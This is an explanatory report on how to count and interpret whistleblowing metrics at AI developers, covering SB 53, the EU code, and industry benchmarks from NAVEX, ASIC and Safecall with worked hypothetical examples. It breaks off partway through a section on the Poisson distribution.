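# Interpreting Speak-Up Metrics at AI Developers: Report Volumes, Substantiation Rates and Retaliation Claims

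## Speak-up figures at AI developers and who sees them

A speak-up system is the set of channels, people and procedures through which staff raise concerns inside an organisation and get an answer. AI developers have such systems, as many large employers do. Some concerns are common to any workplace, such as harassment, fraud or a manager who ignores company policy. Others are specific to the industry, for example that a model has a dangerous ability or that the company is about to release it without adequate testing. Outsiders can seldom check these because the evidence lies in internal tests and unreleased models, so staff are an important source of warning.

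A developer can also use its speak-up system to track how many concerns staff raise, how long it takes to deal with them, how many turn out to be correct, and how many people complain of retaliation. Board members, auditors, regulators and employees may want these figures to judge whether the system works. But few people get to see AI developers' figures, and they are harder to interpret than they look. A low count, for example, can come from a well-run company or from a frightened workforce.

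### The life of a report

Suppose an engineer believes the company released a model before finishing a test that its safety framework requires. A safety framework is a developer's document setting out how it will assess and limit the most serious risks from its models. The engineer writes to the company's ethics hotline. At intake, whoever runs the hotline logs the message with a case number and a date. The concern is now a report, and the engineer is its reporter. If the engineer had only mentioned the worry to a manager, and the manager had written nothing down, no figure would include it. The log provides the total number of reports, the channel each came through and the share that arrived anonymously. Every later measure of time runs from the date in the log.

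Next, in triage, a compliance officer or a lawyer decides what the report is about, how urgent it is and who can investigate it without a conflict of interest. The claim about the unfinished test is a misconduct report because it alleges that someone broke a law or a company policy, and an investigation can find it correct or incorrect. If the engineer had written that the company ran the test but it is too weak to detect the danger, the report would be an AI safety concern, which is a report that a model, product or decision could cause harm whether or not anyone broke a rule. Triage produces the breakdown by subject and the number of reports that go to investigation.

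During review, investigators read the test records, interview the people involved and reach a finding, which is used to calculate the share of reports found correct. The company then records the finding and any remedy and marks the case closed. The case's duration is the number of days from intake to closure.

After closing a case, the company still needs to tell the reporter what it found and what it did. The reporter may accept the explanation, appeal, or complain of retaliation months later. Satisfaction scores, appeal rates and counts of retaliation complaints all come from this follow-up stage.

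The public record is also thinnest on follow-up. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, scores the whistleblowing policies of nine AI companies from 0 to 10 against criteria based on an ISO standard, the ICC's guidelines and the EU's Whistleblowing Directive. The criteria include written acknowledgement within seven days, feedback to the reporter within three months, a formal right of appeal, and at least twelve months of monitoring for retaliation after the investigation ends. Only OpenAI scored above zero on acknowledgement, and only Google did on appeals. All nine scored zero on monitoring after the investigation. A zero is weak evidence by itself, because the institute also gives it where it found no information. But a developer that does not monitor for retaliation after an investigation ends will learn only of the retaliation that someone complains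 about.

Four measures summarise most of this:

- The reporting rate is the number of reports a developer receives in a year per 100 employees.
- The substantiation rate is the share of investigated reports, closed with a finding, that investigators found wholly or partly correct.
- Time to closure is the number of calendar days from receipt of a report to the day the company marks it closed.
- The number of retaliation complaints is the number of recorded claims that someone suffered harm at work for raising a concern or helping an investigation, which is not the number of times this happened.

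A hypothetical developer has 2,000 employees and receives 40 reports in a year. Its reporting rate is 40 ÷ 2,000 × 100, or 2 per 100 employees. If investigators close 25 of the reports with a finding and find 10 of those at least partly correct, the substantiation rate is 10 ÷ 25, or 40 per cent. The substantiation rate excludes the other 15 reports, which may still be open or may have been sent elsewhere at triage.

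### Who oversees the function

The department that handles reports normally holds the records used to compile the figures, so it matters who runs it. In its survey for the 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies who is primarily responsible for overseeing the whistleblowing function. OpenAI answered that the board, the compliance and legal department and the human resources department each have a role, but named no single owner. Meta described a protocol it is still developing for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and catastrophic dangers. Those reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer Z.ai skipped the section, saying nothing had changed since the year before.

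An earlier round, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), put the same question to OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others. Of the three answers it records, two named the board or its audit committee, compliance or legal, and human resources, while the third named only compliance or legal. Sharing responsibility across departments prevents any one of them from burying a report, but it can also leave none of them with the full count.

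The companies' answers about independence were much more uniform. All four in 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026, chose the strongest available answer, which was that the function can open investigations on its own, including into senior management, and can hire outside experts without approval. These answers were self-reported. When the institute scored the policies on whether a provably independent person or department receives the reports, ideally one attached to the board, Google got 8 out of 10, Anthropic 5, and OpenAI, Meta and xAI 3 each. A board member at one of the lower-scoring companies would have good reason to ask who classified the reports before the board saw the totals.

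### What California law requires

Some developers are now legally required to inform their boards. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives certain AI company staff whistleblower protections from 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers must run the internal process described below. LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, identified OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer as of 26 January 2026. The class grows as more companies train models above the threshold.

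The process must let a "covered employee" disclose information anonymously. The Act defines this as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The employee must believe in good faith that the information indicates either a violation of the Act, which includes a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model's help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the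 model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control.

It is unclear how many people this covers. LawAI notes that a broad reading could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, while a narrow one might include only safety team members who work on catastrophic risk. The law doesn't cover contractors on either reading, although developers often use them to test models. LawAI thinks all employees can probably use the anonymous channel to report violations of the law, but not catastrophic risks where no one has broken a law.

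The developer must then give the employee who made the report a monthly update on the status of the investigation and on what it has done in response. It must also share the disclosures and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

The quarterly duty gives the board only a partial view of employees' concerns. The Act requires the company to share what came through one process on a narrow range of subjects, so a director could receive everything the Act requires and know nothing of the harassment cases, the ordinary policy breaches or the safety worries that fall below the catastrophic threshold. LawAI regards the duty as the most important feature of the channel, but goes too far in arguing that it gives the board an accurate overview of those concerns. The Act also does not require any of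 the four measures, so a director who wants a substantiation rate or a median time to closure has to ask for it.

The Act also lets covered employees take the same kinds of concern to the Attorney General. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the employee reports that the office has reviewed since its last annual report. The Act does not require the annual report to give counts, categories or outcomes, or to name developers. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, an employee's confidentiality, public safety or national security, and anything that other laws prohibit. No annual report had appeared by early December 2026, before the duty took effect.

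The summaries go to the Legislature and the Governor. The Act does not require the Attorney General to publish them, and it exempts the underlying employee reports from California's public records law. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* found it unclear whether "Attorney General" means the state's or the federal one. For the summaries, at least, it seems clear that the Act means the state's, since a duty to report each year to the California Legislature makes sense only for a state officer.

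If an engineer raises a concern internally and the developer fixes the problem, the Attorney General may never hear of it, and the first summary would then leave it out. A low total could therefore mean that internal channels work well, that staff do not trust the state with their concerns, or that very few people count as covered employees. A separate annual report from the state's Office of Emergency Services will cover critical safety incidents, not reports from staff.

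*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The Future of Life Institute lists the same duties to provide an anonymous channel and monthly updates in Illinois's SB 315.

### The European code

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) addresses speaking up through company culture. Measure 8.3, in the safety and security chapter, gives examples of what the code calls a healthy risk culture. One example, as summarised by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, is internal reporting channels "that are used and responded to appropriately". Another, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's index, is that the company informs workers of its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find, for instance on its website.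 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also mentions room for staff to challenge decisions internally.

Only the first example bears on figures. It treats use of the channel as a good sign, so a signatory whose hotline received no reports all year could not cite that as proof of health. The example also covers whether the company responded appropriately, which a count of reports doesn't measure. Judging the response requires information about findings, remedies and what happened to the reporters. The example gives no number of reports that would be enough.

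### What the public can see

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, campaigns for developers to publish more. Its open call, *AI Companies*, distinguishes policy transparency from effectiveness transparency. Policy transparency means that outsiders can read the rules on who may report, what they may report and to whom, how the company investigates, and what protection it promises. Effectiveness transparency means that outsiders can see what happened when people used the system. A company could do well on the first and badly on the second, since a good policy does not stop a manager from punishing someone informally. It could also publish its outcomes in full and show that its reporters were unhappy. AIWI's ratings measure only how much a company discloses.

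For the second kind of openness AIWI gives these examples:

- the number of reports received and resolved, with a warning that a low number is not necessarily good
- summaries of outcomes and of what the company put right
- retaliation complaints, and what became of reporters, such as the percentage who left the company
- reporters' satisfaction with the process and the result, and the rate of appeals
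- the percentage of anonymous reports over time
- evidence, for instance from anonymous surveys, on whether staff know, understand and trust the system
- evidence of regular reviews and of the improvements that followed

AIWI's table covers OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral, and marks all six "No" on outcomes. It is out of date on policies, since it lists only OpenAI as having a public one. Anthropic has since published a policy on breaches of its safety framework, though it keeps its general whistleblowing policy internal. The finding on outcomes still held on 3 June 2026, the evidence cutoff for the Future of Life Institute's index. All nine companies in that index, which adds DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to AIWI's six, scored zero for regularly measuring outcomes, timeliness, appeals, anonymity, retaliation and satisfaction. Neither assessment would include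 figures that a developer first published in the second half of 2026.

Neither assessment shows that the developers do not collect such figures. AIWI argues that a company which does not measure these things probably does not take its whistleblowing system seriously, and that one which does could simply publish the figures. The second claim overlooks the risk of exposing people in a small workforce, where a table that shows one report on model testing and one retaliation complaint may identify the person behind both. Rounding the totals or combining several years would remove much of this risk. Companies in other industries do publish. The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among large companies that are open about their systems, including through annual statistics. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 per cent published statistics on whistleblowing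 cases, most of them in the annual report.

Staff may know little more than the public. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies and concluded that a large share did not know about or understand their employer's internal reporting system. AIWI gives no percentage, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity may not be typical. One former insider told AIWI that their company automatically told managers when someone took its training on how to report.

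## Deciding what counts as a report

Before a developer can calculate any of the four measures, someone has to decide which concerns to log and which log entries to count as reports. The reporting rate, the substantiation rate and the time to closure are all calculated from those entries, so changing the rule can change all three even if staff behave as they did before.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies that explain which concerns staff may raise and where to raise them, but not how the company counts them. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no performance indicators in OpenAI's policy and no commitment to report regularly on how staff use the system. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised to monitor its channel but gave no details of what it would measure.

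### Which channels feed the log

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff raise suspected misconduct with their manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, the security investigations team or, in some countries, a grievance committee. They can also use the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. A recipient who can't resolve the matter passes it to someone who can. Compliance tracks the concerns in the review process it oversees, but the policy doesn't specify whether a complaint that a manager settles alone enters that process.

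An organisation's report count can be much lower if it leaves out reports made outside its hotline and web form, such as those made through conversations with managers, emails, letters and visits to the compliance office. NAVEX, which sells reporting software, publishes yearly statistics from its customers' systems. In its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), organisations that track reports from all sources had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees in 2025, compared with 1.06 for those that track only their hotline and web form.

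Counting may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups are made up of different organisations, and a company that logs everything may also do more to encourage people to speak up. But counting probably explains much of it, since 40.8 per cent of all reports in NAVEX's database came through channels other than a hotline or web form. The share must be higher among organisations that track those other channels, because the database also includes organisations that don't.

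The choice of channels affects substantiation rates and the share of anonymous reports, as well as report volume. NAVEX found a median substantiation rate of 39 per cent for web reports and 33 per cent for hotline reports, against 60 per cent for reports through other channels. At the median organisation, 71 per cent of web reports and 50 per cent of hotline reports were anonymous, compared with 3 per cent of reports through other channels. A developer that starts logging conversations with managers could therefore see its substantiation rate rise and its share of anonymous reports fall. Its board might wrongly conclude that investigations had improved and that staff had become less afraid.

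Regulators run into the same difficulty. ASIC (2025), Australia's corporate regulator, surveyed 134 companies and found a median of 0.22 disclosures per 100 employees. It compared this with a NAVEX median of 2.21 for 2024, but warned that the two were not directly comparable. The 2.21 figure matches NAVEX's median for organisations that track reports from all sources. NAVEX's 2024 median was 1.57 across its whole database and 1.04 for organisations that track only web and hotline reports. The companies ASIC surveyed counted disclosures made through designated whistleblower channels, so 1.04 is probably the closest match. It is about five times ASIC's median, while 2.21 is about ten times.

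### Safety concerns that never reach the log

OpenAI encourages staff to raise AI safety concerns through normal business channels first, such as research discussions and launch reviews, because judging them can take a lot of context. Staff can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time if they are unsure how to raise a concern, feel uncomfortable doing so or think it needs more attention. This is a sensible way to fix problems, since the people who understand the model hear about them first, but it means Compliance's log will mostly contain concerns that ordinary discussion didn't settle or that someone didn't want to raise openly.

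An Anthropic employee described a similar habit in an online discussion before the company published its policy. Asked how staff could report a breach of Anthropic's safety framework, the employee said the formal route was to find the internal link, read a two-page policy, write the report on an outside company's anonymous platform and keep a password for follow-up messages. But the employee said they would actually just post the concern in a suitable Slack channel. Colleagues occasionally did this when they wanted to check something, and the employee was confident that they would welcome more serious concerns too.

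A Slack post leaves a written trace but no case number, finding or closing date. If a colleague replies within the hour and fixes the problem, no report is counted, so a company with an empty log may still have plenty of open debate. One employee's account can't establish how often concerns are resolved this way at Anthropic, or whether junior staff feel equally free to post.

Researchers argue about safety as part of their job, so a developer that counted every critical chat message could inflate its total with ordinary technical disagreements. A workable rule is to log a concern once someone asks to escalate it, a manager passes it on, or the person who raised it objects to the answer. The developer can then check a sample of chat threads and launch-review notes each year to estimate how many concerns it failed to log.

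### Misconduct, AI safety and grievances

OpenAI's policy separates AI safety concerns from misconduct, a category that includes workplace health and safety risks. AIWI had found the scope of the company's 2024 policy confusing and considers the separate AI safety category an improvement.

OpenAI's two categories, AI safety concerns and misconduct, still overlap. The company lists noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as an AI safety concern, but it lists intentional violations of its AI safety policies and any violation of AI safety law as misconduct. An engineer who reports an unfinished test may not know whether someone left it unfinished on purpose. Even an accidental lapse could break the law and count as misconduct, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI investigates credible misconduct allegations but does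 not regard its review of safety concerns as a formal investigation, so the label could determine whether a report counts towards the substantiation rate.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower because it covers only suspected noncompliance with its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. An employee who believes a model is dangerous even though Anthropic has fully followed its framework would not be reporting noncompliance, but at OpenAI the same belief would clearly be an AI safety concern. A total from Anthropic's channel therefore can't be compared with OpenAI's total for AI safety concerns.

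The scope also changes when Anthropic rewrites the framework. The company published its reporting policy in December 2025, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. The 2026 version has sections on a safety roadmap and on risk reports, including what the company may redact and how outsiders review them. An employee who thinks Anthropic has hidden too much from those reviewers could now report that as noncompliance. Conversely, if the company deletes a commitment, later conduct that would have breached it no longer counts as noncompliance. A change in the number of noncompliance reports between 2025 and 2026 could therefore come from changes in the framework's wording, so each entry should record which version applied.

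Whether personnel grievances count matters because they can make up a large share of reports. OpenAI's definition of misconduct leaves out purely interpersonal issues unless they involve policy or legal violations. NAVEX tells organisations to exclude nothing from the reporting rate. In NAVEX's 2025 data, workplace conduct made up 47.8 per cent of reports, and 7.9 per cent of all reports concerned abusive or disrespectful behaviour that was neither harassment nor discrimination. A developer that followed OpenAI's definition would probably have a lower reporting rate than one that followed NAVEX's rule.

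Companies in ASIC's survey judged that, on average, only 39 per cent of disclosures qualified for protection under Australian whistleblower law. For 68 per cent of companies, the most common subject was workplace mistreatment, a dispute or a grievance. ASIC asked each company only for its most common type, so this figure doesn't show what share of disclosures were about these subjects.

It is better to count grievances separately than to discard them. A complaint about a hostile manager may be the first sign of pressure on a safety team before a launch, and a separate count lets the board see whether a total of 50 reports includes 30 AI safety concerns or none. A developer that uses a standard list of categories will have to add one for AI safety itself. None of NAVEX's 24 types of risk is specific to AI safety, so a worry about a model could end up under product quality, or in a catch-all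 category that already holds 23.1 per cent of reports.

### Questions, repeats and mixed reports

Some entries are only questions, such as whether the safety framework requires a test before staff can use a model internally. Inquiries like these made up 8 per cent of the reports in NAVEX's database. NAVEX includes them in the reporting rate but calculates the substantiation rate from allegations only. A developer can do the same if it labels its inquiries, but it should also reread them, because a nervous employee may phrase an allegation as a question.

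Multiple reports of the same problem can distort the substantiation rate. Suppose investigators have reached findings on 20 reports and substantiated 8, a rate of 40 per cent. Five engineers then report the same rushed launch, and investigators find that they are right. The rate rises to 52 per cent (13 out of 25) if these count as five reports, but only to 43 per cent (9 out of 21) if they count as one matter. A developer should record both the number of reports and the number of matters, because the first shows how many people were willing to speak and the second shows how many problems they raised. A second message from the same person about the same problem belongs in the existing case.

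A single report can also raise several issues. An engineer might write that a manager told the team to skip a required test, then dropped the engineer from launch meetings for objecting. NAVEX's benchmark classifies each report by its primary issue, and NAVEX advises customers to choose the most serious one. If the developer chooses the skipped test, its annual count of retaliation complaints will not include this report. Tagging every issue avoids this, but the issue totals will then add up to more than the number of reports.

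### Whose reports and which headcount

OpenAI's policy covers employees, interns, agents, the extended workforce and anyone else who provides services to the company. In the EU, it also protects groups such as former employees, job applicants and shareholders where the law requires it. Many of these people can report concerns but aren't included in the headcount. But OpenAI asks extended workers to go to their own employer first if the concern doesn't involve OpenAI employees and isn't an emergency. The employer then tells OpenAI "as appropriate", so some contractors' concerns may never reach OpenAI's log.

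A developer with 2,000 employees and 1,000 contractors that receives 40 reports, 10 of them from contractors, could calculate its report rate in three ways. Dividing all 40 reports by the number of employees gives 2.0 per 100. Adding contractors to the headcount gives 1.33, and leaving them out of both numbers gives 1.5. The first method is closest to NAVEX's formula, which divides all reports by the number of employees even though about a tenth of reports come from third parties. The third is better for tracking a developer's own staff over time, because changes in the use of contractors won't affect it. ASIC similarly asked companies with staff abroad to draw their figures from the same employees they had included in the headcount.

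The date of the headcount also affects the rate, particularly at fast-growing companies. If a developer grows steadily from 1,500 to 2,500 employees during a year with 40 reports, its rate is 2.7 reports per 100 employees on the opening headcount and 1.6 on the closing one. The average headcount gives 2.0 and is the fairest choice.

### One log under three rules

The hypothetical developer from the first section had 2,000 employees, 40 reports and a substantiation rate of 40 per cent. Suppose that those 40 reports were simply every entry in its log:

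| Kind of entry | Entries | Of these, through the hotline or web form |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel grievance | 14 | 5 |
| Misconduct report | 13 | 6 |
| AI safety concern | 8 | 3 |
| Question | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 16 |

Investigators closed all 13 misconduct reports with a finding and found 7 correct. They closed 12 of the grievances with a finding and found 3 correct. Ten of these 25 cases came through the hotline or web form, and investigators found 3 of those correct. Four of the AI safety concerns, all sent by email, were about the same launch.

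| Counting rule | Total | Per 100 employees | AI safety concerns | Substantiation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry | 40 | 2.0 | 8 | 40% (10 of 25) |
| Hotline and web form only | 16 | 0.8 | 3 | 30% (3 of 10) |
| Misconduct and AI safety only, from any channel, with repeats merged | 18 | 0.9 | 5 | 54% (7 of 13) |

The developer could publish any of these rows without stating anything false. The two narrower rules give almost the same reporting rate, yet only nine entries count under both. The first row should be compared with NAVEX's median of 2.36, and the second with 1.06. A board that compared 0.8 with 2.36 would think the developer received about a third of the typical number of reports, when much of the difference came from which channels it counted. The third row is the most useful to the board on serious matters, but it has no counterpart in NAVEX's figures. None of the rows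 includes concerns that were raised and settled on Slack.

### A counting specification

An auditor should ask for the counting rule in writing before looking at any totals. To test it, the auditor can pick some concerns from HR files, security cases and launch-review notes, and check whether each one appears in the log as the rule requires. The specification should state:

- what turns a concern into a report, including one that began in a chat channel or a meeting, and who must log it
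- every channel that feeds the log, with a count for each, and any channel whose records sit elsewhere
- how the developer labels questions, and which measures include them
- the number of reports and the number of separate matters behind them
- whose reports count, with those from contractors and other outsiders shown separately
- which headcount the developer uses, including its date or averaging period and whether it includes contractors
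- the definitions of misconduct, AI safety concern and personnel grievance, the policy version that applied, and who decides borderline cases
- how the developer tags a report with several issues, with retaliation counted even when it is not the primary issue
- how many entries the developer excluded or reclassified, and why
- any change to the rule since the previous year, with the earlier figures recalculated under the new one

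## Comparing report volume with benchmark data

A benchmark is a figure from many organisations, usually a median, that one organisation can compare with its own. As of mid-2026 no leading AI developer was known to publish its report volume, so a developer has to use data from other industries to judge whether its reporting rate is high or low. The main sources are NAVEX, ASIC and Safecall, a British company that runs hotlines and web portals for employers. Their headline figures range from 0.22 to 1.65 reports per 100 employees. Much of that gap exists because the sources include different organisations and count different reports.

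### How NAVEX calculates its median

NAVEX draws its 2025 figures from 4,052 client organisations, which together have 77 million employees and received 2.37 million reports. It calculates a reporting rate for each organisation and takes the median. The result was a record 1.65 reports per 100 employees, up from 1.57 in each of the previous two years.

The spread matters more than the median. Half of NAVEX's clients had rates between 0.71 and 4.36, and the middle 80 per cent ranged from 0.3 to 13.6. An organisation at the top of that wider range receives about 45 times as many reports per employee as one at the bottom.

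A median gives a company with 400 employees the same weight as one with 400,000. Other averages of the same data are much higher. Dividing all the reports by all the employees gives 3.1 per 100, and NAVEX's mean, which excludes the highest and lowest 5 per cent of organisations, is 3.52. A board member who hears that a developer is "at half the NAVEX average" needs to know which average is meant. The median is usually the right one, since a few organisations with very high rates raise the others.

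### The organisations NAVEX leaves out

NAVEX includes only organisations that received at least 10 reports during the year, so the minimum reporting rate for inclusion is higher for smaller organisations. A company with 10,000 employees needs at least 0.1 reports per 100 employees to enter the database, a company with 1,000 needs 1.0, and a company with 500 needs 2.0.

Suppose 100 companies have 500 employees each, and each receives an average of 5 reports a year, a rate of 1 per 100 employees. In any one year, about three of them will receive 10 or more reports by chance alone. Only those three enter the database, each with a rate of at least 2.0, so the median for companies of this size is at least double the true rate.

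NAVEX's medians by size fit the pattern that a 10-report minimum would produce. The median is about 3.3 for organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees, while for every larger size band it has stayed between roughly 0.9 and 1.4 over the past four years. ASIC, which kept companies with few or no reports in its sample, found that rates rose with size. Among companies with a dedicated web page for whistleblowers, the median rose from 0.15 for those with fewer than 1,000 employees to 0.45 for those with 5,000 or more. The two sources cover different countries and kinds of report, so the contrast isn't proof, but the minimum probably explains much of NAVEX's high figure for small organisations.

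NAVEX's appendix warns about this kind of distortion in general terms. In its example, nine values, three of them zero, have a median of 0.4. Leaving out the zeros raises the median to 0.55, even though the organisations have not changed.

This matters most for young AI developers. A developer with 500 employees and 4 reports has a rate of 0.8 reports per 100 employees, about a quarter of NAVEX's median for its size band. NAVEX's database can't show whether 4 is unusual, because it contains no company of 500 people with 4 reports, however common such companies are. The developer's board therefore can't conclude from this comparison alone that staff are afraid to speak.

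### ASIC's survey

ASIC didn't start from a client list. It set quotas by industry, size and stock-market listing, then picked companies mostly at random to fill them, with extra financial firms because it regulates that sector. The 134 companies that answered reported 8,095 disclosures between July 2024 and June 2025. The median rate was 0.22 per 100 employees and the mean was 0.65. Thirty companies, or 22 per cent, had received none. (What a zero means is the subject of a later section.)

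The mean is three times the median because thirteen companies received nearly 74 per cent of all disclosures in the survey. The ten mining companies averaged about 366 disclosures each and together received 45 per cent of the total.

The survey represents companies that receive few reports better than a vendor's database does, but its data are rougher. Companies supplied their own figures, which ASIC didn't verify, and could give approximations where they had no exact numbers. Half of the companies included employees outside Australia. ASIC chose the sample to reflect corporate Australia "without necessarily being statistically significant".

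ASIC's median is about a fifth of 1.04, NAVEX's hotline and web median for 2024. Three differences account for some of that gap:

- **Region.** NAVEX's 2024 median for the Asia-Pacific region was only 0.94 even with every channel included.
- **Low counts.** A company with 3,000 employees at ASIC's median would receive 6 or 7 reports a year, so NAVEX would exclude it. Removing just the 30 companies with no disclosures would lift ASIC's own median to somewhere between 0.26 and 0.50.
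- **Reporting channels.** NAVEX's clients have all bought a reporting system. In ASIC's survey 36 per cent of companies had no dedicated web page for whistleblowers, and their median was 0.05, against 0.32 for companies that had one.

Differences in legal definitions, which ASIC also lists, may play a part. The gap is poor evidence that Australian staff are unusually silent.

### Safecall's rate for outside hotlines

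Safecall's *Whistleblowing Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers about 1,200 organisations with more than six million employees. It gives a 2025 rate of one report per 365 employees, or 0.27 per 100. The rate includes only reports made through Safecall's own phone line and web portal, not those its clients receive directly.

The amount left out can be large. A manager at Poundland, a British discount retailer, told Safecall that only about 20 per cent of the company's reports come through its service. If the same were true of every client, which nobody has shown, the full rate would be about 1.4 per 100, close to NAVEX's median.

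Safecall also calculates its rate differently. Its *Benchmark Report 2024* (2024) includes clients of every size, removes the 5 per cent with the most reports and the 5 per cent with the fewest, and divides the remaining clients' total reports by their total number of employees. Large clients therefore count for more than small ones, whereas NAVEX's median counts all clients equally. Safecall has no 10-report minimum, although removing the bottom 5 per cent excludes some of the clients with the fewest reports.

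Safecall's rate has risen every year since 2020, when it was one report per 520 employees, and reports per employee have increased by about 42 per cent over five years. A developer whose rate stayed flat over that time would have fallen relative to the benchmark, so it should compare its figures with benchmark data from the same year.

### Region, ownership and sector

NAVEX's overall median mainly reflects North American organisations. In NAVEX's *2026 Regional Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026), organisations headquartered in North America received more than nine in ten of the reports. Their median was 1.86 reports per 100 employees, compared with 0.83 in Asia-Pacific and 0.77 in Europe. Medians also differ within regions depending on which channels organisations track. European organisations that track only hotlines and web forms had a median of 0.50, compared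 with 0.95 for those that track every source.

NAVEX's median also differs by ownership, at 1.94 for private companies and 1.19 for public ones. If a developer listed its shares, its rate would look better against the new comparison group even if no one had behaved differently. NAVEX doesn't adjust these medians for size, so if its private clients tend to be smaller, the 10-report minimum may have produced part of the difference.

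Benchmarks are harder to match by sector. Retail, health care and finance are the largest industries in NAVEX's database. The information industry, which includes software publishers in standard American classifications, ranks eleventh. NAVEX's free report doesn't give reporting rates by industry, though the company sells custom reports that break the data down this way.

Safecall publishes rates for 28 sectors. In its *Benchmark results by industry sector*, airports and airlines have the highest rate, with one report per 125 employees. Technology and pharmaceuticals share the lowest, with one per 1,000 (0.10 per 100). Professional services have one per 750. Technology was also among the lowest sectors in the 2024 edition.

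The exact sector figures are much less dependable. Safecall recommends using them "for indicative purposes only", because they depend heavily on how many employees it believes each client has. In that edition the rate for education had risen almost tenfold in a year. HRreview's *Whistleblowing reports ‘reach record levels’ as employee confidence grows* gives Safecall's 2024 rate for non-profit organisations as one report per 100 employees, the highest of any sector. A year later the rate was one per 375. Non-profit staff are unlikely to have become so much less willing to speak up in twelve months. A change in which organisations Safecall serves, or in a few large clients' headcounts, is a more plausible cause.

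The sources also differ on which sectors have the most reports. Mining had the highest median in ASIC's survey, at 1.41 per 100 employees, but Safecall puts it below the all-sector average, at 0.20. Professional services are above the overall median in ASIC's data but well below the average in Safecall's. ASIC's sector medians are based on few companies: ten in mining and nine in professional, scientific and technical services. Only three companies in the survey came from information media and telecommunications, too few for ASIC to give a median.

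An AI developer could reasonably call itself a technology company, a research organisation or a professional services firm. The choice changes the comparison, so the developer should make it before looking at the figures and keep to it in later years.

### A developer with 12 reports

A hypothetical developer has 3,000 employees and received 12 reports last year through its hotline and web form, a rate of 0.40 per 100 employees. The table shows how many reports it would have received at each benchmark rate.

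| Benchmark | Reports per 100 employees | Reports at a company of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NAVEX, organisations tracking every channel | 2.36 | 71 |
| NAVEX, whole database | 1.65 | 50 |
| NAVEX, hotline and web form only | 1.06 | 32 |
| NAVEX, European headquarters, hotline and web form only | 0.50 | 15 |
| Safecall, all sectors | 0.27 | 8 |
| ASIC, companies of 2,500 to 4,999 with a web page for whistleblowers | 0.23 | 7 |
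| ASIC, all companies | 0.22 | 7 |
| Safecall, technology | 0.10 | 3 |

Someone could use real benchmarks either to alarm the board, by pointing out that 12 reports is about a sixth of the first figure, or to reassure it, by pointing out that 12 is four times the last.

The developer's position within each distribution gives a fairer picture. In NAVEX's database, about 6 per cent of organisations have rates below 0.25 and another 10 per cent between 0.25 and 0.49, so the developer is in the bottom sixth. Among NAVEX clients that track only hotlines and web forms, the middle half of rates runs from 0.5 to 2.5 and the middle 80 per cent from 0.3 to 6.7, so the developer's rate is low for that group but within its ordinary range. In ASIC's survey, 53 per cent of companies had rates of 0.25 or less, so the developer is above the median.

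Even among organisations with 2,500 to 5,999 employees, the NAVEX median is about 1, more than double the developer's rate. The 10-report minimum has less effect here than on a company of 500, but it still matters. With three fewer reports, the developer would have been left out of the database, and any similar companies with 9 reports or fewer are already missing from it.

Location might explain more. If the developer has its headquarters in Europe, the closest benchmark by region and channel is 0.50, and receiving 12 reports instead of 15 is unremarkable. If its headquarters are in the United States, the board has a better reason to ask why the number is low.

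The mix of reports may also help explain a low volume. NAVEX found that organisations with the lowest reporting rates receive a much smaller share of reports about workplace conduct, such as harassment and disrespectful behaviour, and a larger share about accounting. If the developer sends personnel grievances to a separate HR system, its 12 reports could include as many serious allegations as 30 reports at a company that logs everything together.

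### How much of the difference is chance

With only 12 reports, luck affects the total. An employee might happen to see something in January rather than December, or might be on leave when a problem occurs. Statisticians often model such counts with the Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the average is λ reports a year, the probability of receiving exactly k reports is:

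P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

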